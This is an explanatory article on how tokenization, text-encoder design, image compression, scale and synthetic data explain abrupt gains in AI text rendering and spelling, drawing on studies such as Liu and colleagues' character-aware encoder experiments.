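# Forecasting sudden gains in narrow AI skills from changes in architecture and tokenization

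## How can a design change give a model a skill that it lacked?

A narrow skill is an ability that one well-defined kind of task can test, such as spelling a word or copying a string of characters. Most narrow skills improve gradually from one model to the next. A few have made abrupt gains, much larger than the earlier trend would suggest, either between successive models or within a short stretch of one model's training. One example is producing legible text in generated images. In 2022 the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion still listed legible text among the things their system could not produce, as Liu, Garrette and colleagues noted in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022).

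Researchers often explain progress in AI by scale, meaning the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the amount of training data and computation. Some abrupt gains may instead come from replacing a component that was an information bottleneck, one that discarded or hid something the skill needs. The missing ability then appears without any growth in the model. If that is right, someone who understood the component could have predicted the gain. Judging this explanation requires knowing where information can be lost. In text models, it can be lost very early, before the model has done any real computing.

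### Where the spelling of "strawberry" disappears

Language models compute with numbers, so text must first be converted into a sequence of numbers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, subword tokenization, which splits text into frequent character sequences, or tokens. This is a compromise between numbering whole words and numbering letters. Giving each word its own number would make the vocabulary impractically large, and the model could not handle any word outside it. Numbering letters keeps the vocabulary tiny but makes the sequences long, so they take more computation to process. The most common subword method, byte-pair encoding (BPE), began as a data-compression algorithm. It starts from single characters, merges the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text into a new unit, and repeats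 until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. That size is typically 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026).

The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4 splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" and replaces these pieces with the numbers 496, 675 and 15717, according to *The Strawberry Problem*, a newsletter from the company Electe. For the later GPT-4o, the same word with a space in front of it is a single token, number 101830, according to the discussion under *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

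Each of these numbers only identifies a row in an embedding table. The row is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the model then works on. According to *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-2 had 50,257 possible tokens and therefore a table of 50,257 rows. Training adjusts the rows so that tokens that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, and the row for "berry" comes to resemble the rows for other fruit. No step in training writes the letters b, e, r, r and y into that row.

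That lookup discards the spelling. The ten letters of "strawberry" become three vectors, or only one, so the model's input no longer shows how many r's the word has. Liu and colleagues call such models character-blind, and they call models with direct access to the letters character-aware. A byte-level model is character-aware because it reads text as single bytes, so "strawberry" arrives as ten separate units. BPE hides the spelling of common words most thoroughly, because it merges frequent sequences. For T5, a Google language model, 87% of the most frequent 1% of English words were single tokens, while rarer words were usually split into several.

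Developers accept this loss for efficiency. A token covers about four characters on average, as *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters* points out, so a character-level model needs roughly four times as many positions for the same text.

### The parts of an image generator

Image generators inherit the problem through their prompts. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes three main components of a system such as Stable Diffusion. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. Guided by these vectors, the image generator starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture is left. To save computation, it works on a small compressed grid instead of pixels. Developers train the third component, an autoencoder, beforehand to compress pictures and restore them, and its decoding half expands the finished grid into a full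 image. The autoencoder drops fine detail that viewers hardly notice. Newer systems keep this design but use different components. For instance, *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the text encoder in Qwen-Image-2.0 is a language model that also processes images.

An image generator can lose information whenever one component passes its output to the next. A character-blind text encoder passes on no direct record of the spelling, and an autoencoder that blurs fine detail can spoil the thin strokes of a letter even if every earlier step was correct. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) cites faithful reproduction of fine typography as a strength of the autoencoder chosen for the LongCat-Image generator. *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), a survey of the field, warns against assuming that a bigger text encoder is better, partly because generators often fail to use information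 that the encoder supplies.

### Three routes to a missing skill

The most direct remedy is to replace the component that hides the information. LongCat-Image uses an ordinary language model as its text encoder, but its developers added a character-level tokenizer for text the user puts in quotation marks. The system then learned text rendering faster and from less data. A change of encoder can also extend the range of languages a system accepts. The image generator Lens uses a strong language model as its encoder and accepts prompts in languages that its image training did not cover, according to *Lens* (2026).

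Sometimes the old design lacks an operation rather than information. Given the sequence A B C A B, a good language model predicts C, because C followed B the first time. To do this, the model must mark each token with its predecessor, then use the marks to find the earlier match. Models with a single layer never learn to do this. When Olsson and colleagues (2022) built the marking step into the architecture, one-layer models learned the skill, and deeper models learned it earlier in training than before. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as proof that an architectural change can control whether a mechanism forms at all.

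A large enough model can also infer information that its input doesn't show directly, such as spelling. Ordinary text contains small clues. Commenters on *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters* mention capitalised words and typing errors, which split into different tokens from the usual form and so reveal something about its letters. Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that processes tokens rather than individual characters, spelled more than 99% of English test words correctly, presumably from such clues. Liu and colleagues named this the "spelling miracle".

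That possibility makes it risky to blame the design whenever a skill is missing. For example, the Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on it when the prompt held one worked example. Its developers named the architecture as a possible reason and proposed a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. That explanation was reasonable, but PaLM, which like GPT-3 reads only from left to right, later scored well above chance at 540 billion parameters, so the skill didn't require the new design. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) concludes that more scale was enough.

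The training data may instead supply the fact directly. A web page that spells out a word letter by letter provides the spelling of that word and little else. One LessWrong commenter guessed that Anthropic's Claude had improved on the strawberry question, but not on similar questions about other words, because the question was by then all over the internet. For image generators, captions that repeat the lettering in a photograph can also supply spellings. Liu and colleagues suspected that this would be inefficient, since each token would have to appear in its own captioned picture.

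These routes should have different effects. A component that gives the model access to letters should help with nearly all words, in small models as well as large ones. Inference from clues should improve with model size, and a model that learns answers directly from its data should fail where the data lack them. Developers tend to change design, size and data together, so the cause of a jump between two released products is seldom clear. Matched comparisons, in which the models differ as nearly as possible only in the component under study, are much better evidence. Liu and colleagues ran one on text encoders.

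### Jumps that come from the scoring

Before looking for a cause, one should check whether the measure accounts for part of the jump. Suppose a test asks a model to spell ten-letter words and scores it by exact-match accuracy, which counts an answer only if every letter is right. If the model gets each letter right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is *p*¹⁰. Raising *p* from 90% to 99% therefore raises that chance from about 35% to about 90%.

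At lower per-letter accuracy, the curve is almost flat. When a model improves from 50% to 70% per letter, its expected errors per word fall from five to three, but its exact-match accuracy rises only from 0.1% to about 3%, which a small test might not detect. Steady progress on letters then looks like a long period without improvement followed by a sudden gain. Any pass mark can produce this effect. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a continuous score rises smoothly with scale while the benchmark reports only the probability that the score exceeds a threshold.

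This calculation became central to a dispute. In their 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until about 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply, and their scores on unscrambling the letters of a word rose in a similar way. Wei and colleagues knew about the scoring problem, and found that the loss, a continuous measure of how little probability a model gives to the right answer, improved even in small models whose accuracy was near chance. But they considered scoring an incomplete explanation, because sharp rises also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a model to get a long answer entirely right.

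In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of scoring method can make smooth improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters *N*, as (*N*/*c*)^α with α negative. The probability of a correct token is then exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), and accuracy on an answer of *L* tokens is roughly that probability raised to the power *L*. Plotted against *N*, this accuracy resembles the published jumps. When they rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by counting wrong tokens, the jumps became smooth slopes. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under the original strict scoring. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two measures: exact match, and a multiple-choice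 grade that gives credit only when the correct option has the highest probability.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not deny that real emergence can occur, and some jumps remain when the metric is changed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet among the tasks on which even partial-credit scores jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to one of the smooth replacement metrics, the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities, because it can improve without the model getting better at telling right options from wrong ones. Barez and colleagues argue that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, and that nobody has yet settled which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

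Spelling fits the formula only loosely. A character-blind model has probably either learned a token's spelling or not, so its letter errors come in clusters, and its per-letter accuracy may rise nearly as steeply as its exact-match score. The gain matters even if a smoother measure makes it look gradual, because a poster with one wrong letter is still misspelled. A forecaster who had tracked per-letter accuracy might still have noticed progress well before whole words came out right.

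### Forecasting that a skill will come, and when

A conditional forecast has the form "if developers change this component, this skill will improve". To make one, a forecaster has to know what information the component keeps from the model and what the skill requires. Researchers can often test the forecast by training small models with and without the change. The forecast doesn't include a date, so a forecaster can be right about the effect of a change but wrong by years about when developers will make it.

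When a model gains the skill depends partly on when a developer decides to make the design change, and that decision depends on cost as much as on knowledge. Google's byte-level model ByT5 was already available in 2022, but working byte by byte slows down both training and use, so its good spelling was not enough to predict when anyone would build such an encoder into a product. A model may also gain the skill first through scale or new data, as happened through scale with Word in Context. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that chance affects when a skill appears during training even when design, data and size are fixed.

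## Why did image generators misspell words, and what did a different text encoder change?

In April 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, but it could not reliably write two words on a sign. The paper that introduced it, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022), illustrates the problem with the system's attempts at "A sign that says deep learning". *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (2022) reports that DALL-E 2 often drew gibberish for the prompt "An image of the word airplane".

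*TextPecker* (February 2026) describes image generators that could write a good deal of text without any component built for the purpose, though some characters still came out distorted or missing. The earlier misspellings remain useful for studying forecasts because DALL-E 2's developers published a diagnosis before anyone had solved the problem, and other researchers then tested that diagnosis.

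### The developers' diagnosis

DALL-E 2 relied on CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. CLIP converts a picture or a caption into an embedding, a vector that summarises it. DALL-E 2 used the user's caption to predict the CLIP embedding of a suitable picture, and a diffusion model then drew a picture from that embedding. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that the embedding did not precisely record the spelling of words in a picture. That would be unsurprising, since CLIP can match a photograph of a shop with its caption without recording every letter on the shop's sign.

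The diffusion model also received the caption directly, through a separate text encoder. This didn't supply the missing letters, because the caption was split into BPE tokens, which don't show how words are spelled. Ramesh and colleagues pointed out that the model could therefore learn to write a token only if its training images had shown that token written out.

They offered the first explanation only as a possibility, thought the tokens probably made the problem worse, and tested neither idea. DALL-E 2 first drew each picture at 64×64 pixels and then enlarged it, which its developers blamed for poor detail in crowded scenes. The low resolution might also have spoiled the lettering. *StyleGAN-T* (2023) reported incoherent text from another generator that used CLIP, and suggested a larger language model would probably fix this.

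These explanations lead to different forecasts. If the encoder is too weak, a larger one of the same type should help. If tokenization is the cause, a small encoder that reads letters should beat a large one that doesn't. If the resolution is the cause, changing the encoder should make little difference. In December 2022, Liu and colleagues published experiments that help decide between these explanations.

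### A spelling test without pictures

Liu and colleagues first tested text encoders in isolation, using a benchmark called WikiSpell. The model receives one word from the online dictionary Wiktionary and must output its letters separated by spaces. Only a completely correct answer counts. The researchers sorted the words into five groups by frequency in a large collection of web text and drew 1,000 test words from each group. The top group contained the most common 1% of words, and the bottom group contained the rarest half, including some that never appeared in the collection.

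Liu and colleagues compared the character-blind T5 with the byte-level ByT5 at several sizes. Both models consist of an encoder, which converts the input into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the output. They trained only the decoders, on 10,000 other words, and kept the encoders fixed. This resembles the setup of an image generator, which usually has to work with whatever a fixed encoder's output contains. They also tested PaLM with 20 worked examples in its prompt and no extra training.

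The table gives some of their results for English, as the percentage of words spelled correctly.

| Model | Parameters | Commonest 1% of words | Rarest half of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 250 million | 14 | 29 |
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | 66 | 65 |
| ByT5-Base | 300 million | 97 | 97 |
| ByT5-XXL | 13 billion | 98 | 98 |
| PaLM 8B | 8 billion | 84 | 69 |
| PaLM 62B | 62 billion | 99 | 97 |
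| PaLM 540B | 540 billion | 100 | 99 |

ByT5-Base spelled far better than T5-XXL with less than 3% of its parameters. A byte-level model essentially only has to copy the input and add spaces, so the high score didn't require much learning. It does show that a decoder can recover the letters from ByT5-Base's encoder output, whereas it can't recover many of them from T5-XXL's.

The smallest PaLM to match ByT5-Base had 62 billion parameters, about 200 times as many as ByT5-Base. Liu and colleagues called this kind of ability the "spelling miracle". They did not trace the source of PaLM's knowledge, but suggested pronunciation guides in dictionaries, alphabetical lists and words that people had spelled out with hyphens as possible sources. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM spelled between 97% and 99% of words correctly in every frequency group, which suggests that robust spelling requires fewer parameters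 than the 100 billion-plus they claimed. Even that model is about 13 times the size of the T5-XXL encoder, which has 4.6 billion parameters and was large by the standards of image generators at the time.

The largest PaLM model also spelled less accurately outside English, getting 89% of Arabic words right and only 63% of Thai words. ByT5-Base scored at least 98% in all seven languages tested. Increasing a model's size could therefore teach it to spell, but this required a much larger model and was less reliable than giving it direct access to the letters.

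### Why common words were harder

T5 generally spelled rare words better than common ones, although one would expect a language model to do best on the words it has seen most often. The effect was slight for T5-XXL with a frozen encoder, but clear when the whole model could be trained. T5-XXL's accuracy then rose from 65% to 90% on the rarest words, but only from 66% to 68% on the most common ones.

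A rare word is split into tokens that also occur in other words, so the model can learn how to spell them from the training examples. A common word is usually a single token. If that word is in the test set, its token never appears in the training examples, and training on other words can't teach the model its letters.

Not every character-blind model shows this reversal. The smallest PaLM spelled 84% of the most common words and 62% to 71% of the words in the other groups. Perhaps the web contains more clues to the spelling of common words, and PaLM had learned enough of them to outweigh the effect of tokenization.

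### The same encoders in an image generator

Better spelling in text might not produce better lettering in pictures, because an image generator might not use the spelling information. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained five generators modeled on Imagen, a Google system that used the T5-XXL encoder. Two used the character-blind encoders T5-XL and T5-XXL, two used the byte-level encoders ByT5-XL and ByT5-XXL, and the fifth was a hybrid that joined the output of T5-XXL to that of ByT5-Small.

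All five trained for 500,000 steps on Laion-400M, a public collection of captioned images from the web. In a random sample of 100 of these images, about 71 contained text. The encoders stayed frozen. To save computation, Liu and colleagues trained only the first stage of the generator, which draws at 64×64 pixels.

The main test, part of a benchmark called DrawText, used 500 prompts that asked for a sign with a given word written on it. The words came in equal numbers from the five frequency groups. Each generator made 2,000 pictures, four per prompt, and Google's text-recognition software read the results. A picture passed only if the whole word was right, ignoring capitalisation.

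The character-aware generators beat the T5 generators by more than 25 percentage points on the most common words and by more than 30 on the rarest. They did so at 64×64 pixels, so low resolution cannot have been the main obstacle to writing a single prominent word, though it may still have mattered for small print.

The figures in the paper's conclusion are different, and their baseline is not stated: a rise from 75% to 94% on common words and from 47% to 83% on rare ones. The 19-point rise on common words is too small for the baseline to be the T5 generators, where the gain exceeded 25 points. The figures do fit a comparison with Imagen-AR, a version of Imagen that Liu and colleagues had trained further on uncropped pictures. The character-aware generators beat Imagen-AR by more than 15 points on common words and more than 30 on rare ones. Imagen-AR had trained over six times as long as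 they had, so the conclusion's figures probably understate the effect of the encoder.

The text-recognition software introduced a bias in the same direction. Liu and colleagues checked 128 pictures by eye and found that the software never accepted a misspelled word but rejected some correct ones. The words were spelled correctly in 34% of the rejected ByT5-XXL pictures they checked, compared with 9% of the rejected T5-XXL pictures.

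### Two sources of error

The kinds of mistakes are further evidence about the cause. Some occurred only in the T5 generators, which wrote words roughly as they sound ("accomidate" for "accommodate", "Torondo" for "Toronto"), added letters ("debust" for "debut"), and made irregular verbs regular ("fighted" for "fought"). On 23 common irregular verbs, the T5 generators wrongly added "-ed" in 11% of pictures, and the character-aware generators never did. A generator that makes this error has evidently received the verb's meaning and tense but not its spelling, and has filled in plausible letters.

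Other mistakes appeared in every generator. Letters went missing, appeared twice, ran together or had the wrong shape. Liu and colleagues attributed these mistakes to the part of the generator that draws the picture, and concluded that no change to the text encoder would remove them.

Repeated attempts help to separate the two sources of error, because drawing more pictures doesn't help if the encoder hasn't supplied the spelling. If a generator misspelled each word in 30% of its pictures purely by chance, it would get all four pictures of a word wrong for fewer than 1% of words. The T5 generators got all four wrong for 10% or more of the most common words, and the ByT5 generators for none of them. In 100 attempts at the word "exquisite" in calligraphy, the T5-XXL generator never spelled it correctly.

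A forecaster could have used this distinction to estimate which errors a new encoder would fix and which would remain. This would have required sorting the errors by type and counting the words that a generator never spelled correctly, because the average error rate alone was not enough to predict how much a new encoder would help.

### What the byte-level encoders cost

The byte-level encoders were worse at some tasks other than spelling. Liu and colleagues showed people pictures from pairs of generators for 200 varied prompts. Image quality was similar, but on about 60% of prompts the raters thought the pictures made with T5-XXL matched the prompt better than those from the purely byte-level generators. The byte-level generators did better on lettering and on counting objects. They were particularly poor with unusual colours, and might draw a yellow banana when given a prompt for a red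 one.

Liu and colleagues offered two possible reasons. They had used the same guidance weight, a setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture, for every generator without tuning it. ByT5 was also trained on about 70 times less English text than T5, because its training data covered more than 100 languages and contained fewer words overall. If either reason is correct, processing text as bytes did not make the loss inevitable.

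The hybrid kept the large gain in spelling and avoided most of the loss, following prompts about as well as T5-XXL, within the margin of error. ByT5-Small added 220 million parameters, making the encoder 4.8% larger. On 175 harder prompts, many of which a professional graphic designer had helped to write, raters preferred the hybrid to T5-XXL for text accuracy, image quality and fit to the prompt. All the generators still often failed to render longer phrases correctly, such as "Please refrain from arguing with the chimpanzees".

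The hybrid should have made a forecaster think developers were more likely to adopt a byte-level encoder. Replacing T5 with ByT5 would have improved lettering but weakened some general ability, and a company might well have refused that trade. Adding a small byte-level encoder alongside T5 avoided that loss and required little extra computation.

### Could another difference explain the gain?

Training a large text encoder is expensive, so Liu and colleagues used existing ones, which differ in more than tokenization. ByT5 is multilingual, while T5 learned mainly from English, and their sizes differ. The image generators also accepted up to 256 bytes from ByT5 but only 64 tokens from T5.

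Most of these differences should not have helped ByT5. Multilingual training tends to weaken a model's English, and the test words were English. The two input limits allow roughly the same amount of text, since a T5 token covers about four bytes, and a prompt for a one-word sign fits easily within either. The ByT5-XL encoder is also 43% smaller than the T5-XXL encoder, yet the generator that used it spelled much better.

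The text-only tests allow a cleaner comparison, between ByT5 and mT5, a multilingual, character-blind relative of T5. In *ByT5*, Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) built their model from mT5 with as few changes as they could, trained it on the same multilingual collection and matched the total number of parameters at each size. In the multilingual version of WikiSpell, mT5-Base spelled 7% of English words correctly and ByT5-Base spelled 98%, although ByT5 was trained on only about a quarter as much text.

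Encoder depth might have helped ByT5, but it cannot account for ByT5's better spelling. Xue and colleagues found that byte-level models work best with a deep encoder, and gave ByT5's encoder three times as many layers as its decoder, whereas mT5 has equal numbers. Yet mT5-XXL spelled only 71% of the English words, even though its encoder has 24 layers and ByT5-Base's has 18.

The hybrid is the best control in the image experiment. It keeps the whole T5-XXL encoder, so it loses none of T5's ability with English, and it adds only the small ByT5-Small encoder, whose obvious contribution is information about letters. Together with the pattern of errors, this is strong evidence that access to characters caused most of the improvement in spelling. The evidence covers only generators with frozen encoders. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the result holds for systems such as Google's Parti,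 whose encoders are trained along with the rest of the generator.

Later work helps explain why a larger encoder of the same type might contribute so little. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied three newer generators from the Stable Diffusion and FLUX families. They replaced the vectors for each word in a prompt with averages taken from unrelated sentences with the same word in the same position. The averages preserve a word's identity and position but discard the rest of the prompt's context. An AI judge rated the resulting pictures about as highly as those made with the ordinary encoder output.

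Much of a large encoder's sophistication may therefore go unused. Spelling is a property of the individual word, so it should survive this averaging if the encoder recorded it. The point about spelling is an inference, because Spingarn and colleagues did not measure it. They left out prompts with rare or misspelled words because the generators often failed on those even with the full encoder output.

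### Letters also need shapes

To write a word, a generator needs information about which letters the word contains and what those letters look like. Liu and colleagues' ByT5-XXL generator could draw a black dog playing with a ball from prompts in eleven languages, including Greek, Hindi and Japanese. But it could not write the word for "dog" on a sign in Greek, Russian or Chinese, even though its encoder had access to the characters in all of these languages. About 95% of the captions in Laion-400M were in English, so the training data presumably had too few examples of other scripts for the generator to learn their shapes.

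Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024) later addressed this second requirement in *Glyph-ByT5*. They argued that a text encoder should be character-aware and also aligned with glyphs, the visual forms of letters. They used graphics software to produce up to a million pictures of text, each paired with the words it showed. They then trained ByT5-Small so that its vectors for a piece of text matched an existing image model's vectors for the picture of that text. The training set included deliberate misspellings, such as "Hdppy" for "Happy", so the encoder had to learn to distinguish words that differ by a single letter.

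They added this encoder to SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion that uses CLIP encoders. They also fine-tuned the generator on graphic designs such as posters, and altered it so that the area inside each text box responded only to the new encoder. Either the user or GPT-4 could specify the boxes. On the team's own benchmark of 1,000 design prompts, accuracy rose from less than 20% to nearly 90%.

The intermediate results of Liu, Liang and colleagues suggest that reading characters had a smaller effect than those two figures alone would imply. The table shows word-level precision, roughly the percentage of written words that were correct.

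| Text encoders used with SDXL | Texts of up to 20 characters | Texts of over 100 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP encoders | 22 | 19 |
| CLIP and T5-Large | 48 | 26 |
| CLIP and ByT5-Small | 61 | 42 |
| CLIP and ByT5-Small, trained on 500,000 glyph pairs | 93 | 83 |
| CLIP and ByT5-Small, trained on 1 million glyph pairs | 94 | 89 |

The comparison between T5-Large and ByT5-Small comes closest to isolating the effect of tokenization. ByT5-Small, the byte-level encoder, scored 12 points higher on short texts and 16 points higher on long ones, despite being smaller. Training the same encoder on pictures of text then added 32 points on short texts and 41 on long ones. Access to characters helped, as DALL-E 2's developers would have expected, but it accounted for the smaller part of the total gain. A forecast based on tokenization alone would have correctly predicted an improvement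 but greatly underestimated its size.

Enlarging the encoder improved accuracy much less than adding training data did. With 100,000 training pairs, Liu, Liang and colleagues enlarged their glyph-trained encoder from 292 million to 963 million parameters, and accuracy rose by less than 3 points on short texts and less than 1 on long ones. Increasing the training data from 100,000 to 1 million pairs raised accuracy from 86% to 94% on short texts and from 75% to 90% on long ones. The team also tested DeepFloyd IF, a separate generator with the large T5-XXL encoder, which scored 18% on short texts, below SDXL with its much smaller CLIP encoders. The two systems differ in many ways, but the result doesn't support the idea that a larger language model would be enough to fix spelling.

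The most useful data were synthetic pictures of text with exact labels, which were easy to produce and taught the encoder something that ordinary captions conveyed poorly. Later developers also combined the two remedies. *LongCat-Image Technical Report*, for example, describes a system that used a character-level tokenizer and was also trained on large numbers of synthetic text images. In the last stage of training, the developers rewarded the system when text-recognition software could read its lettering correctly.

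## How much of the later progress in image text came from scale, data or other changes?

The first DALL-E, from 2021, could put words on teapots and shopfronts, though imperfectly. DALL-E 2 was much worse at this, as Gwern Branwen pointed out in *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*. Both systems read their prompts as BPE tokens, so tokenization can't have been the only problem. The leading generators of 2022 that Liu and colleagues listed, including Stable Diffusion, Imagen and Parti, all had character-blind encoders. If such systems or their successors learned to render text anyway, something other than direct access to letters must have helped.

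### Larger encoders and larger generators

Google published Imagen in May 2022, a month after DALL-E 2. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, by Saharia, Chan and colleagues, reports that enlarging Imagen's T5 text encoder improved the results much more than enlarging its diffusion model from 300 million to 2 billion parameters.

That finding provides little evidence about lettering, because the captions used in the evaluation described everyday photographs, which seldom call for written words. One measure, FID, compares the statistics of generated and real images. The other, the CLIP score, uses CLIP to measure how well a picture fits its caption. If CLIP encodes spelling poorly, as DALL-E 2's developers suspected, a misspelled sign would hardly lower the CLIP score even if the caption did call for text.

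Saharia and colleagues also trained two image generators, each with a 1-billion-parameter diffusion model. One used T5-XXL to encode the prompts and the other used CLIP's text encoder. Raters compared sets of eight pictures on about 200 prompts in 11 categories, one of which asked for quoted words, such as a sign with the words "Text to Image". They thought the T5-XXL pictures fitted the prompts better in every category. Neither encoder has direct access to letters, so such access can't explain T5-XXL's advantage on quoted words. Its larger size may explain it, but T5 also learned from text alone and by a different method.

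Google's Parti, published in June 2022, provides better evidence for scale. It is autoregressive, meaning it predicts a picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text. In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained it at 350 million, 750 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters on the same data. When the prompt asked for a kangaroo with a sign that says "Welcome Friends!", the largest model wrote the words accurately and the 3-billion-parameter model did not. The result was similar for a sign saying "Very Deep Learning". All four models read prompts as subword tokens, and the developers had not collected or made data specifically to teach lettering.

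Raters judged that the largest model matched the prompt better than the 3-billion-parameter model 62.7% of the time, and prompts involving writing and symbols had some of the largest gains. Google Research's web page gives 75.9% for this comparison, but the paper reports that figure for a comparison with pictures retrieved from the training data.

General image quality did little to predict the change. FID, where lower is better, fell from 10.7 at 750 million parameters to 8.1 at 3 billion, and then only to 7.2 at 20 billion, even though the precise signs appeared in that last step.

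Yu and colleagues may have made the jump look sharper by how they selected pictures. Each model drew 16 pictures per prompt, and a separate model picked the one that seemed to fit the prompt best. A generator that writes a sign correctly in 1% of its pictures has about a 15% chance of getting at least one right in 16, while one that does so in 10% has about an 81% chance. If the selecting model can recognise correct lettering, a moderate improvement in the generator will look like a new ability.

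It is also unclear how Parti learned to spell. The published layer sizes imply that its text encoder has about 3 billion of the model's 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the 62 billion at which PaLM spelled reliably. Unlike Imagen's encoder, Parti's was trained together with the rest of the generator, so Parti may have learned how to draw common tokens directly from captioned pictures. The largest model's encoder was also first trained on text, although this had helped only marginally in trials with a 3-billion-parameter version of Parti.

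At 20 billion parameters, lettering was still "hit-or-miss". Yu and colleagues reported that a few characters were often wrong even for simple prompts, and that errors increased with more complex scenes.

### Better captions and less compression

OpenAI released DALL-E 3 in 2023. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues attributed many failures of earlier generators to poor captions. Captions from the web often leave out the words visible in a picture. A generator trained on a photograph of a bakery sign with such a caption can learn what the letters look like, but not which tokens they correspond to. The team therefore trained a captioning model to write long descriptions that included prominent words in the picture. These synthetic captions made up 95% of DALL-E 3's training captions, and the team credited them for the model's ability to write text.

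DALL-E 3 still left out letters or added extra ones. Betker and colleagues suspected that T5's whole-word tokens were the cause, and hoped to try character-level language models in future work. OpenAI had released another image generator with a character-blind encoder more than a year after DALL-E 2, and still suspected that tokens caused the misspellings.

"Improving Image Generation with Better Captions", the DALL-E 3 paper, compared the CLIP scores of three generators that were identical except that one was trained on original captions, one on short synthetic captions and one on long synthetic captions. The experiment was well controlled, but it didn't measure how well the models rendered text. DALL-E 3 itself was larger than these models and differed from DALL-E 2 in many other ways. According to a footnote, the developers did not test many of these improvements separately.

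One improvement was to the autoencoder, which DALL-E 3 borrowed from Stable Diffusion. It shrinks a picture eightfold in each direction, so a letter 16 pixels wide and 16 high occupies just four cells of the compressed grid. Each cell holds four numbers, so 16 numbers must describe a letter that took 768 in the original picture. OpenAI kept this compressed grid but trained a new decoder to turn it back into a picture, and reported that this markedly improved fine details such as text and faces.

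Stability AI changed the image compression for Stable Diffusion 3, published in March 2024. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) found that storing 16 numbers per cell instead of four cut the squared error in restored pictures by roughly half. They measured this on pictures in general, so the effect on lettering is uncertain. In *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), NVIDIA describes a newer component for compressing and restoring images that preserves documents and screenshots much better than an earlier one, but still alters some small characters.

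Stable Diffusion 3 also allowed a direct test of T5-XXL, one of its three text encoders (the other two are from CLIP). Its developers switched each encoder off at random 46% of the time during training, so the finished model can work without T5. Raters compared pictures made without T5 to pictures made with all three encoders, and preferred those without T5 in 50% of comparisons on visual appeal, 46% on following the prompt and 38% on typography.

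T5 therefore mattered most for lettering, even though it is as character-blind as CLIP. But Esser and colleagues saw large benefits only for very detailed prompts and longer written text. The earlier SDXL, which also relied on CLIP encoders, wrote only about a fifth of words correctly in the Glyph-ByT5 tests. If Stable Diffusion 3 can write short texts without T5, much of its improvement probably came from other changes. These may include the autoencoder, synthetic captions for half the training pictures, a new architecture that passes information both ways between text and image, and growth to 8 billion parameters. Esser and colleagues tested several of these changes separately, but measured general quality rather than spelling.

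### Teaching lettering with synthetic pictures

By 2025, developers were making training pictures specifically to teach models to render text. Alibaba's Qwen-Image, released in August 2025, uses a language model with 7 billion parameters as its text encoder and a diffusion model with 20 billion. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) explains that many Chinese characters are too rare in natural images for a generator to learn them. Alibaba's developers therefore produced synthetic pictures of text on its own, in realistic scenes and in complex layouts. They discarded any picture whose text was not fully legible.

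Other teams adopted similar methods. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes a curriculum that progresses from single words to paragraphs, and from common Latin scripts to others, including Chinese characters. *SeFi-Image* (2026) attributes the poor lettering of earlier generators largely to insufficient data and inaccurate captions. It treats lettering as a strict mapping from words to shapes, so early training aims for varied text, whether or not the text makes sense in the picture.

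Synthetic pictures also weaken Liu and colleagues' objection that captioned pictures are an inefficient way to learn spelling. If a vocabulary has 200,000 tokens and each synthetic picture contains ten of them, a million pictures would show each token 50 times on average.

The encoder still matters despite the success of synthetic data. LongCat-Image needed less training data with a character-level tokenizer, so direct access to letters and extra data are partial substitutes. A developer who can make data cheaply therefore has less reason to change the encoder.

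It is hard to say how much training on synthetic pictures improved Qwen-Image's text rendering. The system also had a stronger language model and a larger generator than most earlier open systems, and its final score doesn't separate these effects.

### Products whose designs are secret

In March 2025 OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, using a model developers know as GPT Image 1. On LongText-Bench, which tests long passages of text in images, the model scored 95.6% in English and 61.9% in Chinese, according to *LLaDA-Image* (2026).

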